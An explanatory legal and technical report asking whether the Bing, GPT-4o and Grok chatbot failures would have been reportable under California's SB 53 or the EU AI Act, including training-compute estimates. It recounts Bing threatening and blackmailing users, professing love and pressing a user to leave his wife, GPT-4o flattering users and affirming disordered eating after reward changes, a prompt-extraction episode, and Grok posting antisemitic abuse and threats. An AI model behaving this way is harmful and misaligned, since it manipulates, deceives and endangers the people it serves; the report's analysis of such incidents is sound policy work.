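# Whether the Bing, GPT-4o and Grok chatbot failures of 2023–2025 would have been reportable under California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act

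## The two reporting duties and how past failures can be tested against them

An AI incident reporting duty legally requires a company to tell a public authority when one of its AI models is involved in certain kinds of harm. Two of the first such duties apply to developers of the most capable models. One is in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, and the other is in Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act.

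Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and professed love to one of them in February 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users after an update in April 2025, and xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. No company had to report these failures under either law, because the EU duty began to apply on 2 August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The more useful question is whether the companies would have had to report them if both laws had already been in force, since a similar failure today would fall under the same texts.

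### What incident reporting is for

Governments have long collected reports of this kind in other industries. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board collects reports of aircraft incidents, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of car defects, and two federal health agencies jointly run a database of suspected vaccine side effects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew on these examples in recommending "adverse event reporting" for AI. They wrote it for a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill, in 2024. The report came out in June 2025, between the GPT-4o and Grok episodes.

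Bommasani and colleagues argued that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every bad outcome. When something goes wrong, the developer is usually better placed than the government to know about it, and rival developers may unknowingly have the same flaw in their own models. Reports share the developer's knowledge with both. Bommasani and colleagues put particular weight on harms that nobody anticipated. A regulator does not have to list every hazard in advance, because it can define an incident by its outcome, such as material harm to life, property or someone's finances, and learn the causes from the reports. They also expected the burden to be fairly light, since a company has to report only when an incident has occurred.

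Incident reporting has several weak points. Compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with vaccine reactions. Reviewing reports also costs money, and one estimate for the federal cyber-incident program runs to billions of dollars over ten years. Reporting seems to work best where the reporter and the regulator want the same thing, or where the law gives reporters some protection. It is not clear that either condition holds for a company whose chatbot has just embarrassed it.

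The experts advised making the reporting criteria broad enough to cover risks that nobody foresaw. But they also recommended starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" and revising it as reports come in, because overly inclusive criteria in other fields had buried important reports among unimportant ones. So if the Bing, GPT-4o or Grok failure falls outside California's list, the omission may be an oversight, or it may be the narrow start they recommended.

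Whatever the list contains, applying a reporting duty to a particular event comes down to four questions:

1. Does the law cover this company and this model?
2. Is the event one of the listed kinds?
3. Did the model cause it, in the sense that the law requires?
4. When did the company know?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, no report is required. The fourth determines the deadline and, in practice, can also determine whether a report is made at all, because a company cannot report a failure it has not noticed.

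### The two laws in outline

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A "frontier developer", roughly a company that has trained a model using computing power above a very high threshold, must report any "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident arose from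 the company's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES has to review only those from developers. All reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

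The EU duty applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does. This is a voluntary code of July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the AI evaluation organization METR, gives the deadlines as two days for serious disruption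 of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI and xAI have both signed this part of the Code. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

The Commission also published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as lawyers noted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This partly addresses the incentive problem that Bommasani and colleagues raised, but it doesn't protect companies from bad publicity or from lawsuits by users who have other evidence.

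### The reasons each legislature gave

California's Legislature gave its reasons in the findings that open the statute. One finding is that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence", which repeats a principle from Bommasani and colleagues almost word for word. A more specific finding is that timely reports are meant to let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models that may threaten the public.

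The three episodes fit these two aims differently. A chatbot that flatters a user in a mental health crisis is a post-deployment impact, but it is hard to describe as a dangerous new capability. The binding definitions in SB 53 lean toward the second aim, since they center on catastrophic risk, loss of control and tampering with a model. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident also require that harm has already happened, a condition added late in the bill's passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists among the bill's recent amendments a narrowing of some categories to events that "actually result in harm". The same analysis presents the bill as an attempt to implement the experts' recommendations. The narrowing is consistent with their advice to start small, but it fits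 less well with the Legislature's own finding that authorities need to learn promptly of "emerging risks to public safety".

The EU's legislators wrote less about why they wanted reports. *Recital 115*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, presents reporting as a backstop. If the development or use of a model causes a serious incident despite the provider's efforts to prevent risks, the provider should track the incident and report it along with possible remedies.

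The aims of a related duty, Article 73, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems, are stated more fully. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives them as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. It seems reasonable to infer that the reporting duty for general-purpose models serves the same ends, but the draft guidance itself, available as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), expressly excludes that duty.

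### Models, systems and changes after release

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Under recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. GPT-4o is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around it. Microsoft built Bing's chatbot around an OpenAI model, while xAI makes both the model and the chatbot called Grok. The distinction matters because Article 55(1)(c) binds the provider of the model, but the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to the malfunctioning of a system.

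The Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model in general, which leaves the boundary between models and systems vague. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents to find a clearer one. Their paper, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. A system, under this proposal, is one or more models plus an interface and anything else that connects them to the outside world. The proposal isn't legally binding, but it fits recital 97 and is easy to apply.

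On that test, a released chatbot can come to behave differently in three ways:

- The developer trains the model further and swaps in the new version. The parameters are different, so the model itself has changed.
- The operator rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's messages. Every new conversation can change at once, although the parameters are exactly what they were. Sun and colleagues treat a stored system prompt as part of the system and not of the model.
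- A user keeps talking. The chatbot's earlier replies and the user's messages become part of the input for the next reply, so after a long exchange the model is working from material that its testers may never have tried. Nobody at the company has altered anything, and on this definition the user's input belongs to neither the model nor the system.

Roughly speaking, GPT-4o is a case of a new version, Grok of new instructions and Bing of long conversations.

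A company could try to defend itself by arguing that a bad system prompt is not a failure of the model. Sun and colleagues describe a criminal case in which the court also considered what developers had added to a model. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that explicit content was an inherent ability of the model, but the court focused on their additions, including changes to system prompts and the configuration of safety constraints.

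That reasoning helps a model provider when somebody else built the product, but much less when one company is responsible for both. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider's duties continue to apply when the model is integrated into a system. They also extend to modifications after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Sun and colleagues also concluded that a provider does not escape its obligations by packaging a model with other components. Causation remains open, because a provider under the duty can still dispute that its model, rather than the instructions around it, led to the harm.

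SB 53 separates models from systems less clearly than the EU AI Act does, and both a broad and a narrow reading of "model" seem defensible. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based *system* that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very close to the EU's definition of an AI system. Read literally, this could cover a whole chatbot, including its system prompt. Other parts of the statute suggest that the model is only the trained component. A frontier model is something a developer has *trained*, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

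### Testing past events against later laws

The test assumes that both laws were in force on the day of each episode, in the form that first applied, with the Code of Practice in place and the Commission able to enforce. Everything else stays the same, including the companies' models, the amount of computing used to train them, and what the record shows the companies knew. The test probably understates what a reporting duty would have revealed, because a company under one might have kept better logs or looked harder for injured users. There is no good way to estimate how much more it would have found.

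Each of the four questions then gets one of three answers for each episode and each law. An answer is *clear* when the law's wording and the documented facts settle it. It is *arguable* when the facts are known well enough but the wording supports more than one reading, as with the status of a system prompt under SB 53. It is *unknown* when the company has not disclosed the deciding fact, such as the computing used to train a model or the number of users who came to harm. The distinction between arguable and unknown is useful because better drafting or official guidance can resolve an arguable point, while an unknown one needs disclosure.

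If the model behind Bing was too small for California's threshold, Microsoft would have had no legal duty to report anything. But companies have since trained much larger models, and the same conduct from one of those might be reportable. Even when the answer to the first question is no, the later questions are therefore answered as if the model were covered. This separates episodes excluded only by the model's size from those that no version of the definition would cover.

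## What happened with Bing, GPT-4o and Grok

Users and journalists published screenshots and transcripts of the conversations, so there is little doubt about what the three chatbots wrote. The causes are less certain because nearly everything known about them comes from Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The companies had the logs and the code, but also an interest in making the failures look brief and fixable. No outside investigator appears to have checked their explanations.

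### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft launched its chatbot on 7 February 2023 as part of a new version of Bing, its search engine. Its launch announcement described a limited preview in which anyone could try sample queries but had to join a waitlist for full access. Microsoft planned to expand the preview to millions of users within weeks. The chatbot ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT and customized for search. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the model was GPT-4.

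The announcement also mentions a "Prometheus model", which was Microsoft's name for its own techniques for working with OpenAI's model. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, most of Prometheus seems to be part of the system rather than the model. It's less clear whether Microsoft or OpenAI customized the underlying model for search, and whether the customization changed its parameters. The answers could affect which company counts as the model's provider.

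Bing's failure appeared after Microsoft released the chatbot and some people held much longer and more personal conversations with it than the company had expected. No update triggered it. Fortune (2023) found that an earlier version had already sent hostile messages to a user in India months before the launch.

Bing's chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its developers' code name for the project. Some early complaints were fairly mild. Fortune (2023) reported, for example, that the chatbot insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they tried to correct it.

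Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, persuaded Bing to reveal what appeared to be its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. Five days later, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. Bing, which could search the web while answering, correctly listed some public details of his life and then called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

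Von Hagen also tweeted a harsher line from Bing: "My rules are more important than not harming you" (marvinvonhagen, 2023). This was an alarming answer from a search engine, but von Hagen had posed the choice himself. The technology site BGR reported that he had asked Bing to weigh protecting its rules against harm to him.

Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded his screen while the Bing chatbot threatened him, writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then deleted its messages. It also told a journalist from The Verge, without evidence, that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams.

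The fullest record comes from Roose (2023), a technology columnist at The New York Times. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, he described a two-hour conversation on the evening of 14 February, and he also published the transcript. He began with ordinary questions about the chatbot's name and rules, then brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality people hide. He asked Bing to describe its own and to be as unfiltered as possible. Bing at first said it didn't know whether it had one. After he encouraged it further, it wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When he asked what extreme actions it might take, it described engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. Microsoft's safety filter appears to have deleted that message immediately.

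After about an hour, the chatbot wrote that its name was really Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. He replied that he was happily married and tried to change the subject. For much of the next hour, it kept returning to its love for him, told him that he and his wife did not love each other, and tried to persuade him to leave her. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice with links, then went back to asking for his love.

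Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot beyond its usual responses. But his prompting explains the first hour better than the second, because the declarations of love continued while he was trying to stop them. He also pointed out that the chatbot could write about hacking and spreading propaganda but had no way to do either.

The documented harm is slight. Roose had trouble sleeping afterward. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk because the chatbot's abilities were limited. Neither man reported an injury or financial loss, and contemporary reports about other users describe unpleasant conversations but no lasting consequences. The waitlist limited how many people could encounter the problem, although Microsoft had testers in more than 169 countries.

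On 15 February, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about its first week of testing. The post said the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most users would never see it.

The explanation makes sense, because a model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. After an hour of talk about secret desires, the conversation looks more like a drama than a web search, so an emotional reply becomes likely. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that the further a user leads a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

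Conversation length explains Roose's case well, but it may not explain von Hagen's. Published accounts of his exchange include only three questions, far fewer than 15, though they may leave some out. Web search seems a more likely cause. Von Hagen's tweets about the chatbot's rules were public, so a search for his name could have added a story of conflict between him and Bing to the text that the model was continuing. Microsoft's explanation did not cover this possibility.

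Microsoft announced a fix on 17 February, in a second post in its series *The new Bing & Edge*. The company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft expected few people to notice, since only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

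The caps prevented long conversations, but as far as the posts show, Microsoft did not change the model itself. It began to loosen the caps within a week. A third post, *The new Bing and Edge*, announced an increase to six turns per session and 60 per day and attributed the original caps to "a handful of cases". By June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so the company had presumably made other improvements by then.

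### GPT-4o, April 2025

In GPT-4o's case, OpenAI changed the model itself. It put the model into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI published two accounts of the update that went wrong, and the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how such updates work.

OpenAI starts with a model that it has already trained on a large body of data, and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

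OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when they are wrong or at risk. User ratings can encourage it because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

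An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 9. The main signal alone favors the honest reply. If the two signals count equally, the honest reply averages 6 and the flattering one 6.5, so training favors flattery without anyone having decided that flattery is good. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and its system is certainly more complicated than this.

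Besides praising users excessively, the updated model was, by OpenAI's account, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Bloomberg for one of the more troubling examples. A user pretending to have an eating disorder wrote about embracing hunger and dizziness and asked for affirmations celebrating that state, which ChatGPT provided.

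That example shows what the chatbot could write to someone who was ill, but the user was not ill and nobody was hurt. It also doesn't show how the previous version of GPT-4o would have answered. A comparison of the two versions on the same prompts would be much better evidence of what the update changed, but neither of OpenAI's posts included one.

OpenAI acknowledged a risk of harm but reported no injuries. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it conceded that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress". In its second, on 2 May, it raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. OpenAI did not say in either post whether it had looked for users who had come to harm.

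This gap matters because ChatGPT had so many users, 500 million a week according to OpenAI. If the update had seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be 500 people, and a company that didn't look for them could easily miss them. There is no evidence that the update seriously harmed anyone, but with this many users, a lack of reported injuries in the first week is weak evidence that there were none.

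Even a confirmed injury would be hard to attribute to the update, because GPT-4o's sycophancy was not confined to it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk "for a while" before the update, and the company described the version it restored only as "more balanced". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out in July to identify the harms of ChatGPT's sycophancy, after press reports about users whose conversations had sent them "spiraling". Such a case might involve the April update or months of conversations with other versions.

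OpenAI's two explanations of the cause are compatible but differ in emphasis. In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later, it blamed the combination of changes in the update and called this an "early assessment". It also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post shows how much each change contributed. The update as a whole is still a convincing explanation for the shift in behavior, because OpenAI had altered the kind of signal that would produce it and had launched the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

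By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback ended about five days after the rollout began, and for about three of those days users had the new model without the corrective prompt.

Training had caused the problem, but OpenAI could reduce it with new instructions alone. This makes it harder to distinguish model failures from system failures, because improvement after a prompt change is not good evidence that a prompt was the cause.

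OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. It later cited the rollback as a successful use of its incident response capabilities when responding to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. OpenAI evidently considered the episode an incident in the ordinary sense, whether or not it would have legally counted as one.

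### Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok is also a participant of sorts on the social network X. A user can tag @grok in a post, and the bot replies in public. Bing's and ChatGPT's conversations were private unless a user chose to share them, whereas Grok's replies could reach, and harm, people who had never used it. The bot was running on a model called Grok 3 at the time, according to PolitiFact (2025), and xAI replaced it with Grok 4 on 9 July.

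xAI changed Grok at least twice before the worst posts. On Friday 4 July, Elon Musk, who controlled both xAI and X, announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). PolitiFact found that xAI also added a line about "politically incorrect" claims to Grok's published system prompt that weekend. xAI blamed the posts that followed on a later change, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July.

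In a thread on X several days later, xAI (2025) described this second change as an update to code "upstream" of the bot. Such code helps assemble the model's input. According to xAI, the update unexpectedly added old instructions that the company had stopped using. Some were harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the original post. Others told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

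By the next day, Grok was posting antisemitic replies. An X account with a Jewish surname had posted a hateful comment about children who died in floods in Texas. TIME's *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific' Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that when a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with such posts, Grok named Adolf Hitler. Grok also commented on the account's surname, and when another user asked what it meant, Grok claimed that people with such names, "often Jewish", kept turning up in left-wing extremism. PolitiFact quoted another reply in which Grok referred to camps and called total measures effective. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein, and later described this as satire.

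Some posts targeted real people. One Grok post purported to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account, and accused her of celebrating the children's deaths. A charity worker who shared the hateful account's name had to explain publicly that she had not written its comments. Grok later posted that the account appeared to be fake. Other users got Grok to write threatening posts about a named X user, including descriptions of violence against him.

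No physical injury has been publicly linked to these posts. The documented harms are to people's reputation and dignity, and to Jews as a group. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the episode as an incident because the posts harmed communities and violated human rights. That classification has no legal force, but it shows that a definition of "incident" can cover an event without physical injury.

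xAI's explanation is the most technically detailed of the three. The company reported running "ablations", experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to find out which ones are responsible for a result. It traced the behavior to three instructions:

- The first told Grok that it was willing to offend people who are politically correct.
- The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post in its response.
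- The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI concluded that these instructions together led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values. If a thread already contained hate speech, Grok tended to reinforce it. Microsoft had similarly said that Bing copied the tone of its users, but xAI had explicitly instructed Grok to do so.

xAI also wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The evidence supports a narrower claim. If the posts stopped when engineers removed the three lines, then the lines were necessary for the failure, but it doesn't follow that they were sufficient. Many people could receive an instruction to be engaging and unafraid of giving offense without praising Hitler, and another company's model might also have refused. American Action Forum's *Generative AI Output Oversight*, an analysis from a US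 policy institute, suggests that the link Grok drew between Jewish surnames and "anti-white hate" may have come from its training data. The institute did not test this, and xAI has not published its experiments. The likeliest explanation may be that the instructions brought out something that training had left in the model.

Musk gave a simpler explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Compliance cannot be the whole explanation. Users did try to provoke Grok, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for.

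xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, roughly 16 hours after the code change, and said that none of its other services had been affected. The 16 hours are probably a fair measure of how long the old instructions were active. They may understate how long Grok was producing antisemitic material. The OECD's entry bears the date 6 July, the day before the code change. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, also described an upgrade over the holiday weekend that went badly at first and "then it got worse". TIME even attributed the instructions themselves to the update of 4 July, although xAI dated their return to the night of 7 July. One way to reconcile these accounts is that the weekend's changes caused a milder problem and the old instructions made it much worse.

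To fix the bot, xAI deleted the added instructions, reorganized the surrounding code and simulated the threads that had triggered the posts. It also promised to publish the new system prompt. Many of the offending posts disappeared from X.

A related problem soon appeared in Grok 4. According to an xAI explanation quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the new model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. xAI adjusted the prompts again. Web search had brought news of a chatbot's past behavior into its later answers, as may also have happened with von Hagen and Bing.

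xAI had already promised tighter control over Grok's instructions that spring. After Grok produced Holocaust denial in May 2025, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that it would stop anyone from changing the prompts without review. In Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a group of US lawmakers asked what checks it had actually put in place. A code change that brings back old instructions could plausibly slip past a review designed for direct edits to the prompt, but xAI's July account does not settle whether that happened.

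### The facts that matter for the legal tests

The durations in the table run from the launch or change to the first general fix or, for GPT-4o, to the end of the rollback. "None documented" means that the public accounts of the episode itself describe no such injury, not that none occurred.

| | Bing | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Chat feature of the Bing search engine, in limited preview | ChatGPT | The @grok bot on X |
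| Model | GPT-4, customized for search | GPT-4o, in the version of 25 April 2025 | Grok 3 |
| Developer of the model | OpenAI; unknown whether Microsoft altered the parameters | OpenAI | xAI |
| Developer of the product | Microsoft | OpenAI | xAI |
| Type of change | No update after launch; mainly long conversations, according to Microsoft | Further training, which produced a new version of the model | Old instructions added by a code change; model unchanged, according to xAI |
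| Duration | 10 days from launch to the first caps; at least one similar case before launch | About 5 days, including the rollout and rollback | About 16 hours according to xAI; possibly several days for milder posts |
| Fix | Caps on conversation length | New system prompt, then return to the previous version | Bot disabled, instructions deleted, code reorganized |
| Physical injury | None documented | None documented; number of users harmed unknown | None documented |
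| Other harm | Distress and one night of poor sleep | Risk of distress acknowledged by OpenAI; actual extent unknown | Antisemitic abuse, false accusations and threatening posts about a named person |
| Main causal uncertainty | Whether web search contributed to the threats | How much each training change contributed, and how the update affected vulnerable users | How much the model's training contributed, and when the antisemitic posts began |

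## Which companies, models and dates the laws cover

Coverage under both laws depends mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's is a tenth of that, 10²⁵. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities, but one that developers can estimate fairly easily. The developers of the models behind the three failures have not published their totals, so judging whether those models meet the thresholds requires relying on outside estimates.

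### Who has to report in California

SB 53's reporting duty applies to a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

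The rule is less clear for a company that modifies someone else's model. The original training run seems to count toward the definition of a frontier model, whoever did it, so a little fine-tuning could push a model just over the threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the more natural reading, a company that uses little computing power of its own does not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model.

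A frontier developer has to report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The statute encourages, but does not require, reports of harm caused by the developer's smaller models, so it would have required a report about GPT-4o only if GPT-4o counted as a frontier model.

The reporting duty applies to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. They must also publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. For example, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

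The civil penalty for failing to report, in section 22757.15, also applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek a penalty under that section. The developer's employees could still report the violation to the authorities, and Kodama and Chen note that California law protects them from retaliation if they do.

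This gap probably would not have helped xAI. The company was about two years old in July 2025, and its own revenue may have been below $500 million. But the statute also counts the revenue of affiliates, which include companies under common control, and Musk controlled both xAI and X. X's advertising revenue almost certainly brought the combined total over the limit.

### How much compute the three models used

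The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute.

| | GPT-4 (Bing) | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated operations | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Basis of the estimate | Reported hardware and length of training | Scores on standard tests | Hardware, length of training and statements by xAI and Musk |
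| Epoch AI's confidence label | Low-precision | Low-precision | High-precision |
| Share of California's threshold | 21% | 38% | 460% |
| Share of the EU's threshold | 210% | 380% | 4,600% |

If these figures are roughly right, all three models exceed the EU's threshold, but only Grok exceeds California's. Some of the figures are more uncertain than others.

The GPT-4 estimate relies on secondhand reports. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, uses it as an example of a "speculative" estimate, one whose 90% confidence interval runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate. For GPT-4, that interval is about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which includes both thresholds. The uncertainty about compute may be smaller, because the label is based on the least certain of three figures for a model, which are its compute, its size and the size of its dataset.

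The estimate for GPT-4 can also be checked against a report from Inflection, another AI company, that it trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, for which Inflection had published a figure of 10²⁵ operations. On that assumption, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold. For GPT-4 to reach California's threshold, Inflection-2.5 would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times as many as its predecessor. That is possible, but there is no evidence for it.

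Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model to pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. xAI released it two years after Bing's threats to users in February 2023. If SB 53 had been in force then, it probably would not have covered any released model.

GPT-4o is closer to California's threshold. OpenAI disclosed too little to calculate the model's training compute directly, so Epoch AI estimated it from test scores. Using models with known training compute, it fitted a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then read off the compute that would match GPT-4o's scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. GPT-4o would reach the threshold if its estimate were too low by a factor of 2.6, which is well within that range. The estimate may be more likely to be too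 high, though, because newer training methods produce better scores from the same compute.

Later fine-tuning probably doesn't change the result. California's total would include the computing used for OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o and for the sycophantic update of April 2025. But if the original estimate is right, those updates would have had to use another 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations between them to reach the threshold, about 1.6 times the estimate for the model itself. That seems far too much for adjustments to a chatbot's personality and helpfulness.

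OpenAI may still have been a frontier developer at the time because of another model, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold, but its work on OpenAI's spending suggests that this figure could be too low. In that work, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typical of AI training, and large training runs usually achieve 30% to 50% of a chip's peak speed. Multiplying the low figures gives about 9 × 10²⁵ operations and multiplying the high figures gives about 7 × 10²⁶, so most of the range is above the threshold.

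Even so, OpenAI would not have had to report a GPT-4o incident. SB 53 ties the reporting duty to the model involved, so training one very large model does not oblige a developer to report incidents involving its smaller ones. At the time of the update, GPT-4o was available to hundreds of millions of people a week. The law would have required reports on GPT-4.5 instead, which had far fewer users and so could do less damage through everyday conversation.

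Grok 3 is the easiest case. Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was 4.6 times California's threshold, and this is the estimate in which Epoch AI has the most confidence. The bot would probably be over the threshold even if PolitiFact was wrong to report that it was running on Grok 3, because the replacement model, Grok 4, also appears to be well over. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though that figure depends on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

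Grok 3 very likely clears California's threshold, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o likely do not, though this is not known for certain for any of the three.

### The EU's wider category

The EU AI Act's main test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was probably the most capable model available anywhere in February 2023, so it could have qualified even if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute were too high.

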